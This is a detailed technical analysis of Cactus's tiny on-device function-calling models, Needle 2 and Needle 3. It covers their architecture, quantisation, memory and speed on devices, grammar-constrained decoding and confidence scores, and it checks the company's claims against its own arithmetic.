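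The mixing weights can cause trouble in a deep network because each layer mixes the streams again, so even moderately large weights multiply into enormous ones. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *mHC*, using a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. With unrestricted weights, the layers together could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times, and the training loss jumped after around 12,000 steps.

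Their remedy, which Needle 2 also uses, is to make the mixing weights non-negative and to make every row and every column of P add up to 1. The method for doing this is Sinkhorn iteration. The network makes all the weights positive, divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Here is an example with two streams:

| Step | Weights for new stream 1 | Weights for new stream 2 |
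|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Divide the columns | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| Divide the rows | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.71 |
| Divide the columns | 0.68, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.65 |
| Divide the rows | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Limit | ⅔, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅔ |

Suppose the two streams hold the values 9 and 3. The starting weights would turn them into 39 and 12, and repeating that at every layer would make the values explode. The final weights turn them into 7 and 5. The total is still 12, and both values lie within the original range. The values are also closer together, and repeated mixing alone would eventually make the streams identical. They stay different because each layer writes to them with different weights.

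Xie and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds, which leaves the sums slightly off. The largest combined amplification in their model was about 1.6, instead of the 1 that exact sums would have given. Later researchers have looked for cleaner solutions, such as *oHC* (2026), which replaces these matrices with orthogonal ones that preserve the length of what they mix.

With the restricted weights, the 27-billion-parameter model trained stably and ended with a loss 0.021 lower than a model with a single stream. It scored 63.4 on MMLU, compared with 59.0 for the single-stream model, and 51.0 on BBH, compared with 43.8. Training took 6.7% longer. The advantage was slightly larger in models of 3 and 9 billion parameters, which gives no reason to expect it to disappear in small models, but Needle 2 is more than 60 times smaller than the smallest model tested.

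According to Cactus, the streams require "a few dot products per layer". In Xie and colleagues' published recipe, four streams need 4 reading weights, 4 writing weights and 16 mixing weights. Computing each weight takes a dot product between all 2,048 numbers in the streams and the same number of learned parameters, so the 24 weights need about 49,000 parameters. If Needle 2 follows this recipe for both steps of all 27 layers, the streams use about 2.7 million parameters. That is small compared with what widening the network would add, but not negligible in a model of 45 million parameters.

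Cactus has released no measurements of how much the streams help. In the launch thread, minimaltom asked why the company had preferred them to attention residuals, another way to reweight the outputs of earlier layers, and later expressed surprise that the streams had helped with such a small compute budget. HenryNdubuaku answered the question about engrams but not the one about the streams. Researchers know little about what the streams do. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), work on how trained networks use them has only recently begun.

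Cheng and colleagues also combined four streams with engram tables. They gave each stream its own gate for the retrieved rows, and removing the separate gates was one of the three changes that hurt their models most.

### Compute per token

Cactus sums up the savings as the number of arithmetic operations the network performs for each token, in millions (MFLOPs):

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used in matrix multiplication | MFLOPs per token |
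|---|---|---|---|
| Needle 2 | 45 million | 35 million | 70 |
| Transformer of the same shape, with dense layers | 82 million | 82 million | 164 |
| Transformer with about as many parameters | 43 million | 43 million | 87 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 230 million | 460 |
| FunctionGemma (Google) | 270 million | 270 million | 540 |
| Apple's on-device model | about 3 billion | about 3 billion | about 6,000 |

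The arithmetic is right. Each parameter in a matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 35 million parameters require 70 million operations. The 87 in the third row must come from an unrounded figure of about 43.5 million parameters. The count omits the Hadamard transforms, but four of them in every layer would add only about half a million operations.

Needle 2's two parameter counts differ by 10 million. According to the note below the table, the difference is the engram tables, which have 8 million parameters. Rounding can't explain all of the remaining 2 million.

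The figure of 82 million parameters for a transformer of the same shape seems fair to the dense design. It matches a model with 27 attention layers like those in the July study, 27 feed-forward layers made of two 512 × 2,048 matrices, and an embedding table for 8,192 tokens, the vocabulary size of Needle 3. The July study's feed-forward layers were 50% larger, and using them would have made the dense transformer look worse.

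The table leaves out the operations used to compare tokens in attention. Cactus says this number is equal across the rows for the same amount of context, but that is true only of models with the same depth and width. At Needle 2's width, a token that attends to T tokens needs about 4 × T × 512 operations per layer. With Needle 2's window of 256 tokens, this comes to about 0.5 million per layer, or 14 million for all 27 layers. This brings Needle 2's total to about 84 MFLOPs, and more when tokens must keep attending to a long list of tools.

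The transformer of the same shape would need the same extra 14 million operations, so the gap between it and Needle 2 wouldn't change. Cactus doesn't give the depth of the transformer with as many parameters as Needle 2, but at a width of 512 it would have only 13 or 14 layers, and attention would add about 7 million operations. Needle 2's lead over that model would shrink from 17 MFLOPs to about 10, and would disappear at around 600 tokens of context. Greater depth also increased the computation needed for attention in the July study by Ndubuaku and colleagues.

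Leaving out attention also hides an advantage of LFM2.5, which has fewer tokens to compare because eight of its blocks use short convolutions instead of attention. But the gap between 70 and 460 is far too wide for this to change the order.

The comparison with FunctionGemma depends more on what the model is doing. FunctionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, and the embedding table that stores them accounts for 170 million of its 270 million parameters. A model needs the whole embedding table only when it scores possible next tokens, and while reading a request it can skip that step for every token except the last. Reading then takes about 200 MFLOPs per token for FunctionGemma and about 62 for Needle 2, if Needle 2's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens. Needle 2's advantage is therefore about threefold during reading, down from nearly eightfold in the comparison table. The same sentence also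 takes more tokens with a smaller vocabulary, so per-token counts somewhat overstate Needle 2's advantage.

### What Needle 3 changed

Needle 3 keeps the same plan but is wider and shallower at full size, with 20 layers and 768 numbers per token. Cactus made the largest changes in the parts that replace feed-forward layers.

The fixed Hadamard transform gave way to Monarch matrices, a family of large matrices built from small ones. Each of Needle 3's is made from two 32 × 32 matrices. To apply it, the network arranges 1,024 numbers in a square grid, mixes the numbers within each row using one small matrix, and then mixes within each column using the other. Afterwards, every number depends on all 1,024. The two small matrices have 2,048 parameters between them, while a dense matrix of the same size has more than a million. (Cactus doesn't explain how the 768 numbers fill the grid, but the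 network probably pads them with zeros.)

The Hadamard transform is a special case of this construction. In the four-number example, the program first mixed within the pairs and then across them, using the same sum and difference both times. Needle 3 applies the same principle with larger, apparently learnable pieces. Each layer has three Monarch matrices, four diagonals and a non-linear function after the first matrix. This makes the mixing less rigid than Needle 2's and adds few parameters. The change suggests that Cactus found the fixed pattern too restrictive, though the company doesn't say so.

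The engram tables grew much more. Needle 3 has them at five layers instead of two, and they hold 70.8 million of its 121 million parameters, or 58%, compared with about a fifth in Needle 2. Each site has 18,432 slots, but a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million pairs, so collisions are unavoidable. The model relies on most possible pairs being rare and on the gate to suppress bad matches. Cheng and colleagues give some reason to expect the larger tables to help. When they enlarged only a model's tables, the loss kept falling up to the largest size they tried, about 13 billion parameters.

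Attention changed as well. Needle 3 has 12 query heads but only 2 sets of keys and values, so it stores 224 numbers per token in each layer. It also blends each token's queries, keys and values with those of the previous two tokens, which gives every attention layer some information about word order and short phrases before it compares tokens.

According to Cactus, Needle 3 needs less than half the operations of a transformer with the same configuration. It still needs more operations than Needle 2. Apart from the tables, it has about 50 million parameters, which gives 100 MFLOPs per token by the method Cactus used for Needle 2. The Monarch matrices add about 8 MFLOPs, because the network uses each of their parameters many times per token.

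A developer who needs a smaller model can use fewer of the 20 layers, down to 2, which Cactus calls "intelligence laddering". This is possible in principle because each layer only adds to what is already in the streams, so the remaining layers can work without it. The first and last layers always stay. Since the last layer has one of the five engram sites, even the smallest version keeps a table of 14 million parameters. Cactus lists both the 2-layer and 4-layer versions at 29 million parameters. That figure fits 4 layers better, and the 2-layer version probably has about 25 million.

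## Size, memory and speed on real devices

Cactus publishes a 90 MB copy of Needle 2, with 16 bits per parameter, for developers who want to train the model further. The quantised file that runs on a device is less than a sixth of that size.

### Two bits per weight

Most of a network's parameters are weights, which the network multiplies by its inputs. Two bits can distinguish only four values, so 2-bit quantisation replaces each weight with a code for the nearest of four levels. Here is a group of four weights with the levels −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3:

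| Weight | Nearest level | Input | Exact product | Product after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| −0.12 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| −0.33 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | 0.21 | 0.5 |

The four codes take up 8 bits, compared with 64 for the original weights, but the rounded sum is more than twice the exact one. A real layer adds up hundreds of products, so many of the errors cancel out. The remaining errors carry over into the next layer, and Needle 2 has 27 layers.

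Weights are much larger in some groups than in others, so each group needs its own levels, and the file stores a scale for each group. In the example, the scale is 0.1, and multiplying the integers −3, −1, 1 and 3 by it gives the four levels. C-Kernel-Engine's *Quantization Deep Dive* describes two groups whose largest weights are 2 and 0.01. If they shared a scale, every weight in the second group would round to zero.

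Smaller groups fit the weights more closely but need more scales. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, a common choice, would add 2.8 MB to Needle 2. It uses groups of 128 weights, according to THOX, a hardware developer that examined the published files while trying to fine-tune the model. At that size, the scales take up 0.7 MB.

A single large weight can also make a group compress poorly, because it forces the levels far apart. According to its documentation, Cactus Quants, the company's compression method, addresses this with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which Needle 2 also uses to mix the numbers in a token's vector. The transform turns the weights 4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 into 2.1, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.0, and a single level at 2 fits them all well. Cactus explains that the software then applies the same transform to the inputs. This leaves the sum of the products unchanged, so the weights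 don't have to be transformed back.

### What the 14 MB contain

THOX counted 45,211,383 parameters, which would take up 11.3 MB at 2 bits each. But Cactus keeps the embedding table and the weights that control the four parallel streams at 4 bits, which raises the average to about 2.2 bits per parameter.

| Part of the file | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| All parameters at exactly 2 bits | 11.3 MB |
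| Extra bits for embeddings and stream weights | 1.1 MB |
| One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights | 0.7 MB |
| Engine, tokeniser and grammar compiler | up to 1 MB |
| Total | about 14 MB |

The last part is an estimate based on Needle 3, whose engine is a separate file of less than 1 MB. If THOX's average already includes the scales, the total is slightly lower.

Giving extra bits to a few sensitive parts of a model uses space efficiently. When Cactus compressed larger models, raising a quarter of the weight matrices from 2 bits to 3 closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between 2-bit and 3-bit models.

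### Training with rounded weights

Cactus rounded Needle 2's weights throughout training, along with the numbers that pass between layers and the stored keys and values. Developers usually apply this rounding, called quantisation, after training a model.

Training of this kind normally keeps a precise copy of each weight. The network makes its predictions with the rounded weights, and the training algorithm then adjusts the precise copy to reduce the error. In the example above, the rounded sum is 0.5 and should be 0.21. If training moves the second weight from −0.12 to −0.21, it rounds to −0.3 instead of −0.1, and the sum falls to 0.3. The rounded weight is now further from the original −0.12, but the sum is closer to 0.21. Rounding each weight to its nearest level only after training would leave this weight at −0.1 and the sum at 0.5.

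Cactus's tests on other models show how badly plain rounding can fail. Cactus' *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it* gives results for a Google model with 26 billion parameters, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Plain rounding to 2 bits raised the perplexity from 7.25 to 33,827. Calibration, which adjusts the compressed weights using sample text, brought it down to 6.81. The difference between 6.81 and the original 7.25 is within the test's noise of about 2 points, but the result does show that a large model can be compressed to 2 bits after training without a large rise in perplexity.

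When Cactus compressed Gemma 4 E2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to 2 bits, the model lost nearly all its ability to handle requests that need several calls to different functions. On these requests in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calling, the 16-bit model scored 78.00, a 3-bit version 79.67 and the 2-bit version 1.33. Three rival compression methods scored zero. One wrong token can ruin a call, and a request for several calls has more tokens to get wrong. These results give Cactus a good reason to train a 45-million-parameter model at 2 bits from the start.

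Cactus calls the 2-bit quantisation "lossless" and reports no loss on its own tests. In one sense this is almost true by construction, because the device runs the model as Cactus trained it, with no later compression step to damage it. But the tests don't establish that Needle 2 is as accurate as it would have been with 16-bit weights. That would require a comparison with a second model that has the same design and training data but no rounding, and Cactus doesn't report one. Scoring the published 16-bit copy wouldn't be a substitute, because training adjusted those weights to work well after rounding.

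Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model stores about 2 bits of fact per parameter, which gives a theoretical reason to expect some loss. A parameter that occupies only 2 bits can't hold more than 2 bits of information, even with a perfect code, and the network also uses it for everything else it does. A model that mostly copies values out of a request may never come near this limit. If there is a loss, it should appear first in background knowledge that the request doesn't supply.

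### A window of 256 tokens

Without a limit, the key-value cache would grow with every token of a session. If Needle 2 has the same head counts as the models in the July study and stores keys and values at 8 bits, each token takes about 14 kB across the 27 layers. A session of 10,000 tokens would then need 138 MB, about ten times the size of the model.

Needle 2 avoids this with a sliding window. Each token attends only to the most recent 256 tokens, and the engine discards the keys and values of older ones. By the same estimate, the window needs about 3.5 MB. Tool definitions come at the start of a session, so they would be discarded first. The engine therefore keeps them in the cache permanently, along with the system prompt, which can hold facts such as the date and the user's location.

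The file and the window account for 17.5 MB of the 28 MB that a session uses. The remaining 10 MB or so has to hold the pinned text, the grammar and the engine's working space. Cactus describes 28 MB as a fixed ceiling, and the total doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. It may still depend on the tools, because every 100 tokens of definitions would add about 1.4 MB unless the engine reserves a fixed amount of space for them. The engine limits this increase by giving the model at most five tools at a time.

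The window makes the model forget earlier exchanges. A short command, the model's reasoning and the finished call probably take 60 to 90 tokens together, so the window covers the last three or four exchanges. If someone dims the living room, gives five other commands and then says "turn that back up", the original command is no longer in the window. Some information from it may remain, because tokens inside the window can carry information from tokens that have since left it. But an exact value, such as the ID of a contact that an earlier call looked up, is unlikely to be preserved this way.

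Long documents have the same problem. When Needle 2 extracts data, the developer's schema replaces the tools and the document replaces the request, so the engine pins the schema but not the document. If a 400-token receipt has the shop's name at the top, the name is already outside the window when the model fills in the merchant. A developer would have to split such a text into pieces and combine the results.

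In Needle 3, 16 of the 20 layers have a window of 1,024 tokens, and the other four can attend to the whole session. The longer window needs hardly any extra memory, because Needle 3 stores far fewer numbers per token. At 8 bits per number, the 16 windowed layers need about 3.7 MB. The other four add roughly 0.9 MB for every 1,000 tokens, so memory again grows with session length, though slowly. Cactus shows a memory peak of 28.5 MB in a sample answer from Needle 3, barely more than the 28 MB for Needle 2.

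### The engine

Ordinary software might expand the quantised weights to 16 bits before using them, and the model would then take up 90 MB of memory again. Needle 2's engine keeps the weights compressed in memory and expands a few at a time inside the processor's vector registers, small stores that each hold several numbers for one instruction to process together. A typical Arm vector register has 128 bits, so it can hold 64 of the 2-bit codes.

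The engine also does its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. In the worked example, it would multiply the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1 by 3, −1, 1 and −3 and add the products to get 5. It would then multiply by the scale of 0.1, the only step that needs a fraction, to get 0.5. Recent Arm processors have an instruction that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit integers and adds up the products in groups of four. When the engine starts, it checks which instructions the processor supports and chooses matching code.

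The grammar that restricts the output to valid calls also reduces computation. When it allows only a few tokens, the engine scores just those instead of the whole vocabulary, and when it allows only one, the engine skips the scoring. Cactus says this avoids up to 98% of the scoring work for the parts of a call that the format dictates, such as brackets and field names.

The effect on total work is smaller. If Needle 2's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, like Needle 3's, scoring accounts for about 12% of the arithmetic for each token and about a fifth of the data the engine reads. The share of data is larger because scoring uses the embedding table, which has 4 bits per parameter. The engine also has to score the full vocabulary while the model writes a short line of reasoning before each call, because the grammar doesn't apply there.

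Cactus reports a bigger speedup from changing how the engine coordinates processor cores. Some steps for each token run on one core while the others wait. Normally the waiting cores go to sleep, and waking them takes time. Needle's engine keeps them running in a loop instead, which nearly doubled the speed of generating text.

### Speed on a Raspberry Pi, phones and headsets

Cactus reports that Needle 2 reads more than 800 tokens a second on a Raspberry Pi 5 and writes more than 500. It reports 300 to 700 tokens a second on phones under $200, such as Samsung's A series, and 400 to 1,500 on headsets such as the Meta Quest 3S and Apple Vision Pro. It doesn't say which A-series phones it tested, how long the prompts were or how many processor cores the engine used. The sample answers for Needle 2 and Needle 3 both show speeds of 4,300 tokens a second for reading and 850 for writing. These figures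 are probably illustrations, since two different models are unlikely to run at identical speeds.

The figure of 500 tokens a second is plausible for a Pi 5. Including attention, Needle 2 needs roughly 84 million operations per token, or 42 billion a second at that speed. Raspberry Pi gives the processor's peak as about 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the model would use only 2% of it. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. The engine reads about 10 MB of weights for each token, or 5 GB a second, which is nearly a third of the board's peak memory bandwidth.

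Arm's *Run LLMs locally on Raspberry Pi 5 for Edge AI* lists 17 tokens a second for a version of Qwen with 500 million parameters, running on one processor core of the same board. Needle 2 is about 29 times as fast. Having an eleventh of the parameters explains part of the difference, and using four cores instead of one could easily account for the rest. Qwen took an average of 8.2 seconds per answer, partly because it wrote about 140 tokens each time.

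Raspberry Pi, which makes the Pi 5 board, published a test of Needle 2 on its blog in September 2026, presenting it as a way to run local actions without an AI accelerator or internet connection. The Chinese technology site 快科技 summarised the results in *仅14MB！树莓派5纯CPU也能跑AI* (2026). On a Pi 5 with 8 GB of memory, a command to switch on an LED took 78 milliseconds from request to action, and a question about the processor's temperature took 149 milliseconds. When asked for the capital of France, which none of its tools could supply, the model returned an empty answer in 92 milliseconds.

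These times fit Cactus's speed figures. At 800 tokens a second, reading a ten-token command takes about 12 milliseconds. That leaves 66 milliseconds to answer the LED command, enough to write 33 tokens at 500 a second, which is a reasonable length for a line of reasoning and a simple call. The times fit only if the engine has already read the tool definitions, since reading another 150 tokens would take almost 190 milliseconds. The first command after the program starts would therefore take slightly longer. The test supports Cactus's figures but doesn't confirm them, because the summary doesn't give the number of tokens in each answer. Three requests are also too few to show how much the times vary.

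The whole Python program used 46.4 MB of memory in Raspberry Pi's test, of which the model's session took about 28 MB. The other 18 MB presumably went to Python and the demonstration's code. The extra memory makes no difference on a board with 8 GB, but a developer with 32 MB to spare would have to call the engine from a compiled language such as C.

Some commenters in the launch thread questioned Cactus's focus on speed. ComputerGuru asked HenryNdubuaku whether it would be better to give up some speed for "better smarts", because a tool call is only a few dozen tokens long. The objection is reasonable on a Pi 5, where a model five times as slow would still carry out the LED command in about 0.4 seconds. It is weaker for cheaper hardware, where the same model may run many times more slowly. Cactus has since moved a little in ComputerGuru's direction. It reports 400 to 4,000 tokens a second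 for Needle 3 on a Pi 5, depending on the number of layers. The lower figure is presumably for the full model, which would make it somewhat slower than Needle 2.

### Microcontrollers

Cactus has changed its claims about which microcontrollers can run Needle 2. At the top of the launch page, it said the model runs on newer ones "like ESP32-S3", a chip found on boards that cost about $10. Further down, it named a more powerful chip, the ESP32-P4, with 32 MB of external memory. Cactus now uses the P4 as its example in the model card. It also says there that others have reported running the model on an S3 in about 11 MB, but it doesn't name them or link to their work.

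A standard session needs 28 MB of memory, which is too much for a typical S3 board. The chip has 512 kB of fast internal memory, and boards often add 8 MB of slower external memory. Even 11 MB would require a less common version with 16 MB. A port is possible in principle if the processor reads the weights directly from flash, the board's permanent storage. This would save 14 MB of working memory, and a shorter window would reduce the rest.

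Speed would then be the main difficulty because reading from flash is slow, as SequoiaHope pointed out in the discussion below HenryNdubuaku's launch post. The developer slvDev put another language model, with 28.9 million parameters, on an S3 board, where it writes simple children's stories at 9.88 tokens a second, according to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*. That model's weights take up 14.9 MB, about as much as Needle 2's whole file.

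But slvDev's model uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Elektroda explains that 25 million of the parameters are in a lookup table in flash, from which the chip fetches only about 450 bytes per token. The core of the network has 559,000 parameters and fits in the fast internal memory, while the layer that scores the next token is in external memory. Each token needs about 4 million parameters outside the table. Needle 2 also has lookup tables, but it needs about 35 million parameters per token outside them. At the same rate per parameter, it would write about one token a second, and a 40-token call would take most of a minute. A port that fits in memory may still be too slow to control a light.

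The P4 with 32 MB has enough memory for a 28 MB session, though little would be left for the device's other software. Cactus also names the STM32H7 and NXP's i.MX RT chips on boards with external memory. It says it supplies a compiled library for Arm's Cortex-M4, M7 and M55 processors, which covers the STM32H7 and i.MX RT. The ESP32 chips have different processor designs, and the model card lists no ready-made version for them. Neither the launch page nor the model card gives a speed for any microcontroller.

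The smallest version of Needle 3 is an 8 MB file and needs far less computation per token, which gives developers of small devices more room. Cactus has also published notes, based on the first port by an outside developer, for people who want to write their own software to run Needle 3.

### Operation counts and battery life

Cactus presents the whole design as a way to save energy, based on the number of operations per token and the amount of data the processor has to fetch. Needle 2 needs 7 to 85 times fewer operations than the models Cactus compares it with, and in some cases the saving in data is even larger. At 16 bits, LFM2.5-230M has to read about 460 MB of weights for each token, 46 times as much as Needle 2. A 4-bit version would reduce the ratio to about 12.

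Fetching data from memory takes much more energy than multiplying two small numbers, and integer arithmetic uses less energy than floating-point arithmetic. *Integer Quantization* (Khalid, 2026) cites measurements by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University. Adding two 8-bit integers took a thirtieth of the energy of adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers, and multiplying two 8-bit integers took an eighteenth of the energy of the floating-point equivalent. Horowitz published these figures in 2014 for an older generation of chips, and models like LFM2.5 usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so the advantage is probably smaller today.

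Cactus reports no power or energy figures and no battery test. The number of operations can't replace them, because a processor also uses energy while it waits. For example, the loop that keeps Needle's idle cores awake adds no operations to Cactus's count, but it makes those cores draw more power than they would asleep. The loop also lets the engine finish sooner, so only a power measurement would show whether it raises or lowers total energy use.

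In the launch post, HenryNdubuaku wrote that "every MFLOP is milliwatt-hours". This overstates the energy use by a factor of more than 10,000. Suppose a Raspberry Pi 5 draws 10 watts, a high estimate, while generating 500 tokens a second. By Cactus's count, it then performs 35 billion operations a second, so a million operations use about 0.00008 milliwatt-hours. The whole LED command, which takes 78 milliseconds, would use about 0.2 milliwatt-hours.

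At that rate, a hundred commands a day would use about 22 milliwatt-hours, or 0.15% of a typical phone battery. A model that needed seven times as much energy would still use only about 1%. The saving matters more on a watch or a ring, where the battery is far smaller. An assistant that responds to speech also has to listen all day and transcribe what it hears. Needle 2 runs for only a fraction of a second after each request, so listening may well use more of the battery than the model does.

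## How a request becomes a function call

An app sends its tool schemas to Needle 2's engine at the start of a session and then sends each request as text. In Python, the developer can mark an ordinary function as a tool, and Cactus's package builds the schema from the function's name, arguments and description. Suppose a home app has twelve functions, including `set_lights`, `play_music` and `send_message`, and someone types "dim the living room to 30". The engine narrows the twelve functions to five. The model writes a short line of reasoning and then the call, and the engine returns both with a confidence score.

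### Selecting five tools

If an app has five functions or fewer, the model reads all their schemas. If it has more, the engine chooses which schemas the model reads. The retrieval head, a small extra part of the network, turns each schema into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. Cactus describes the head as contrastive, which means training moved the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

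The engine embeds each schema once and can save the results to disk. For every request, it embeds the text and looks for the five closest schemas. A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them number by number and add up the products. If the request's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), then `set_lights` at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and `send_message` at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0.

The engine also rebuilds the output grammar for the five selected functions, so the model can't call any of the other seven. Later steps can't correct a retrieval mistake. If `set_lights` isn't among the top five, the model can only refuse or call the wrong function. A request that needs six different functions can't succeed in one turn.

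There is little public evidence on how often retrieval fails. In one outside test, turnercore's *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9*, the retrieval stage kept the right function for every request that required an action. A large catalogue probably also slows responses, because the five functions can change from one request to the next, and the engine would then have to read new schemas before the model could answer.

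### A line of reasoning

For the lighting request, the model writes `'living room' -> room; 'dim' -> on true, brightness 30`. Each part connects words in the request to one or more arguments. The grammar doesn't apply to this text, so the model can write anything.

The engine's response lists the reasoning after the call, but the engine assembles that response after the model has written both, so the order of the fields doesn't show which the model wrote first. In HenryNdubuaku's launch thread, the commenter alex7o assumed the model wrote the call first and remarked that models do better when they reason first.

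The line helps a developer see why a call went wrong, but it isn't a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. In Cactus's own sample, it gives "dim" as the source of the brightness of 30, although the number comes from "to 30". The model can also produce a call that doesn't match the reasoning.

### Restricting the output to valid calls

The software that runs a language model usually picks the token with the highest score. In grammar-constrained decoding, it first rules out every token that would make the output invalid. Needle's engine compiles the rules from the schemas and checks each token against them byte by byte, because a single token can contain several characters, such as a quotation mark and a comma.

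Here are three points in the lighting call, in slightly simplified form:

| Output so far | What can come next |
|---|---|
| `[` | `]`, which leaves the list of calls empty, or `{`, which starts a call |
| `[{"name": "` | The beginning of one of the five function names |
| `[{"name": "set_lights", "arguments": {"room": "living room", "on": true, "brightness": 30` | `}`, but not another digit |

At the third point, the model might give its highest score to "%", because people often write "30%". The grammar doesn't allow "%" there, so the model outputs the closing bracket instead.

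The range from 0 to 100 works the same way. After a 3, the model can write any digit, because 30 to 39 are all in range. After 30, it can't add another digit, because the result would be at least 300. After 10, the only digit it can add is 0. For a fixed list, such as the thermostat modes "heat", "cool" and "auto", the grammar allows only text that spells one of those words, so once the model has written "h", it can only continue to "heat". Developers can also set a pattern for a piece of text, a maximum length or the number of items in a list.

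A finished call is therefore valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. It names an available function, includes every required argument and contains only permitted values. But the app limits how many tokens the model may write, and a longer answer would be cut off before it is finished. The example in docs.rs sets this limit at 256. Cactus reports that 93.4% of Needle 2's answers on the BFCL benchmark were well formed. It doesn't explain the rest, but some may have been cut off by the limit.

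The grammar can't ensure that the model chooses the right function or the value the user meant. If the model writes "bedroom" instead of "living room", the call is still valid. In turnercore's test of a fine-tuned copy of Needle 2, all the answers to 1,050 requests fitted the schemas, but among requests that required an action, only 0.32% of the answers were entirely right, mostly because the copy returned no call.

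A limit in the schema can turn an impossible request into a valid but wrong call. One of Cactus's examples is a `send_money` function with a maximum of $10,000. If a user asks to send $25,000 and the model writes the amount one digit at a time, it can write 2500, but another 0 would exceed the maximum, so the number has to end there. The app then receives a valid call to send $2,500. It would be safer to leave the maximum out of the schema and have the function reject anything above it.

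Large models use the same technique. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that a recent version of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, supports it. With it switched on, newer Kimi and DeepSeek models produce calls that always fit the schema. A small model benefits more because it doesn't have to use any of its limited capacity to get brackets and field names right.

### Refusals and missing values

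If no function fits the request, the model is supposed to return an empty list of calls, `[]`. It can't chat or explain itself to the user. It gave this empty answer when asked about the capital of France in the Raspberry Pi test that 快科技 summarised. THOX, which makes devices that act on such calls, treats refusal as a main objective because an invented call "fires real actuators".

An empty list doesn't show why the model refused. The app may have no suitable function, retrieval may have left it out, or the model may have misunderstood the request. The reasoning sometimes helps. When a commenter in the launch thread asked the demo to phone a cable company, the reasoning was that there was no tool for making calls. Refusals also have a confidence score, which was 0.41 in this case. Cactus doesn't say what an app should do with a low-confidence refusal, but passing the request to a larger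 model seems sensible.

The model should also leave out any optional argument that the request gives no evidence for. If someone says "turn on the kitchen lights", the call should not include a brightness value. The grammar allows the model to skip the field but can't check where a value came from, so the model has to learn from training when to skip it.

Required arguments are harder to handle when the request omits them. "Dim the lights" names no room, but `set_lights` requires one, so the model has to make up a room or refuse the whole call. A developer can avoid this by making the room optional and letting the function choose a default. Cactus changed this behavior in Needle 3, which leaves out a required argument when the request gives no evidence for it and the schema has no default.

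The engine appears to run some checks on Needle 2's answers. The Rust library's documentation lists a "validation" field in the response that covers negation and ungrounded statements. A negation check could catch a call that locks a door after the user said not to. The documentation doesn't explain how the checks work, and Cactus's model card doesn't mention the field.

### The confidence score

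The score is the lower of two numbers. One comes from a learned head, a small network that takes the whole prompt and the finished call and estimates the chance that the call is right. The other is the decoding probability, which the model assigned to the call's tokens as it generated them. The lighting call has a score of 0.94, so both numbers were at least 0.94.

Cactus doesn't say how the engine combines the probabilities of individual tokens. If it multiplies them, ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and long calls score lower than short ones. If it averages them, one token with a very low probability can have little effect on the score when many others are close to 1.

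According to Cactus, taking the lower number makes failures lead to escalation instead of wrong actions. That is true only if at least one of the two numbers is low when the call is wrong. In the payment example, the decoding probability may well be high. The engine scores only the tokens that the grammar allows, so the probability is presumably relative to those. Once the grammar has ruled out the fifth digit, ending the amount at 2,500 can have a probability close to 1. The call would then be escalated only if the learned head's number were low.

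#### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. About 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 should be right. If an app gets 80 answers with that score and only 60 are right, a developer who trusted the score would expect 8 mistakes and get 20.

The developer has to choose a threshold, the score below which the app asks the user or escalates instead of acting. An app could also use two thresholds. For example, it could act on scores of 0.8 or higher, ask the user when the score is between 0.4 and 0.8, and send anything lower to the larger model.

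The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that a wrong action is C times as bad as having to ask the user. If the chance that the call is right is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and asking has a cost of 1. Acting is better when

p > 1 − 1/C

If setting a lamp wrongly is 5 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 0.8, and if making a wrong payment is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 0.999. These thresholds make sense only if the score is calibrated.

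If the head is calibrated by itself, taking the lower of the two numbers makes the combined score too low on average. This error is on the cautious side, but it leads to more questions and more requests to the cloud.

Needle 2 returns a call even when the call's score is 0, so the app has to check the score. Needle 3 withholds calls that score below 0.1 and puts them in a separate list. The sample code for Needle 3 runs a call that scores 0.7 or above and otherwise asks the user to confirm it.

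#### Evidence from Cactus Hybrid

Cactus has published no calibration data for Needle 2. In the launch thread, the commenter justoneletter doubted that the scores were calibrated and asked how the engine derives them. Another commenter, evmaki, asked how often the score falls on the correct side of a threshold across a large test set. Neither got figures, and the scores users reported from their own trials were mixed.

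HenryNdubuaku said the score is based on Cactus Hybrid, an earlier project that added a similar score to larger models. Cactus lists two of them, Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Needle isn't on the list, and HenryNdubuaku described the technique as "boutique for each model", so the results for those models may not apply to Needle.

Hybrid adds a probe of about 68,000 parameters to Gemma. The probe uses the output of one of Gemma's middle layers, produced while the model answers, to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The confidence score is 1 minus that estimate.

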